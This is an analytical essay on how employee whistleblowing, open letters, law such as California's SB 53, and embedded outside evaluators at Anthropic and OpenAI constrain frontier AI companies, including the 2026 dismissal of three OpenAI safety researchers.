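In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise.

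The clause could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced it, because a former employee with most of her savings in the company's shares had little reason to test it. It also kept current employees from hearing from ex-colleagues why they had left, so they could not tell how many people shared their doubts.

Two weeks after the dispute over these agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that as long as governments exercise no effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks, support open criticism, create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board,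 regulators and independent experts, and refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. The company itself decides whether it has kept to the policy, as it does with its safety framework.

California's SB 53 turned part of the letter into law. An AI developer may not punish certain employees for reporting serious risks or violations of the act, or use contracts to stop them. The risks covered are specific and substantial dangers to the public that arise from the developer's activities and result from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports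 to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who prepares releases and hears about a dropped test may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. She has no breach to report if the company has already amended its framework to make the test optional.

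The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, which includes contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If an employer treats a whistleblower badly, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But most employees of the leading AI companies work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the directive no longer applies.

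*A Public Calling for Private Employees*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, criticises American law for generally protecting whistleblowers most when their reports help shareholders, for example by exposing theft from the company, and least when the harm they report is profitable. The article also argues that governments rely too heavily on compliance officers and should give more power to the engineers and scientists who do a company's main work. SB 53 partly repeats this pattern by giving its special protection to people responsible for risk.

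### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The tools would be technical and political, because governments would need ways to verify a slowdown and rules for it.

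The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists among them Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories worried mainly about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

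Anthropic's leaders signed the statement, and the company had argued in June that the world lacked tools for pacing AI. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that acceleration may become so high "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. This commits OpenAI to very little, because it leaves open when that point comes and who decides that it has.

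The 2018 letter at Google asked the company to cancel a particular contract, so anyone could check whether it did. "Pacing the Frontier" asks a government to build tools, so a signatory who trains the next model at full speed does not contradict it. Signing it also carried much less risk than signing "A Right to Warn", because senior executives were on the list. Even so, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

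The statement may have been most useful for peer norms because it showed employees how many of their colleagues would sign it. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories, by that time 1,386, made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number at OpenAI at 394 in an open letter from October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. A researcher there who had thought she was nearly alone now knew that hundreds of colleagues were willing to say something similar, most of them under their own names.

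### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the three people who wrote that letter around the start of October. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

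OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. It also denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The three gave different accounts. Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had done it, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said she was fired for having access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed when she asked. The three also wrote in their letter that they had coordinated with board members and senior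 executives in their dealings with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

An AI company has good reasons to punish people who mishandle secrets. OpenAI may know facts that it cannot publish, and its employees have to draw their own conclusions without them. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Sharing information with METR had been an accepted part of safety work there. A colleague who saw a security guard walk Korbak out of the building could reasonably decide to tell METR less, whatever the true reason was.

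Before the dismissals, OpenAI seems to have tolerated open disagreement. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz quotes this post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and observes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment.

That silence contrasts with November 2023, when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave over one dismissal. Employees may have believed OpenAI's account or been afraid. Also, unlike in 2023, the facts were unclear, nobody had offered them all jobs, and they had no financial reason to defend the three.

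SB 53 might not help the three in court. It protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, but METR is neither. Korbak believes that OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. If he warned his managers, and the warnings concerned a catastrophic risk, they could count as protected reports. He would still have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

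### A pledge and its match

Peer norms can also operate between companies. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe models during training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

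Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company could satisfy it by showing an auditor a few documents.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists tried to define what credible embedded evaluation would require. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice of partner, the consulting firm Accenture, does not easily fit the last condition. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

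The companies' first negotiating positions also gave evaluators less freedom to publish than their announcements had suggested. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

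Ten days later Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably:

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
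| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training records, and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from December | A handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

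CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical risks of Anthropic's models, needs the company's approval to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities there, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which resembles contract work more than an audit.

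Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that interviews with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". For example, an evaluator who doesn't know that a test exists can't ask for its record. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, although a pilot can expand, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early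 2027.

Reciprocity depends on each side noticing a breach, and the evaluators help by publishing their terms. Anyone at Anthropic could see within a day how OpenAI's offer differed from Anthropic's own. It is harder to see how the companies act under those terms. Transluce will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, which should expose obvious obstruction. Anthropic's arrangement also has a gap, because the company withholds model architecture and some architectures may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. That risk is similar to what worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

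The companies have fewer ways to respond to a breach than the two cashiers in the repeated game, where a thief loses her colleague's trust and help. If OpenAI gives evaluators too little access, Anthropic's equivalent response would be to withdraw METR's access to Anthropic. That would damage Anthropic's own reputation and leave the public knowing less, without harming OpenAI. Anthropic also made its commitment before OpenAI matched it, so the commitment was never conditional. Anthropic can criticise OpenAI in public or try to win over OpenAI's recruits. The evaluators may be able to respond more strongly, because METR works with both companies and could leave one of them and say why. But the companies choose their evaluators, so one that leaves may be replaced by a less demanding one.

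An agreement to slow down would have the opposite problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no company can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. If one company broke such an agreement, the others could respond at once by resuming their own work, which would deprive the offender of its lead. But they would first have to find out, and a company can train a model in secret for months. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay if every company let them see its large training runs and tell the others when one had started. None of the published terms at Anthropic or OpenAI gives them that role.
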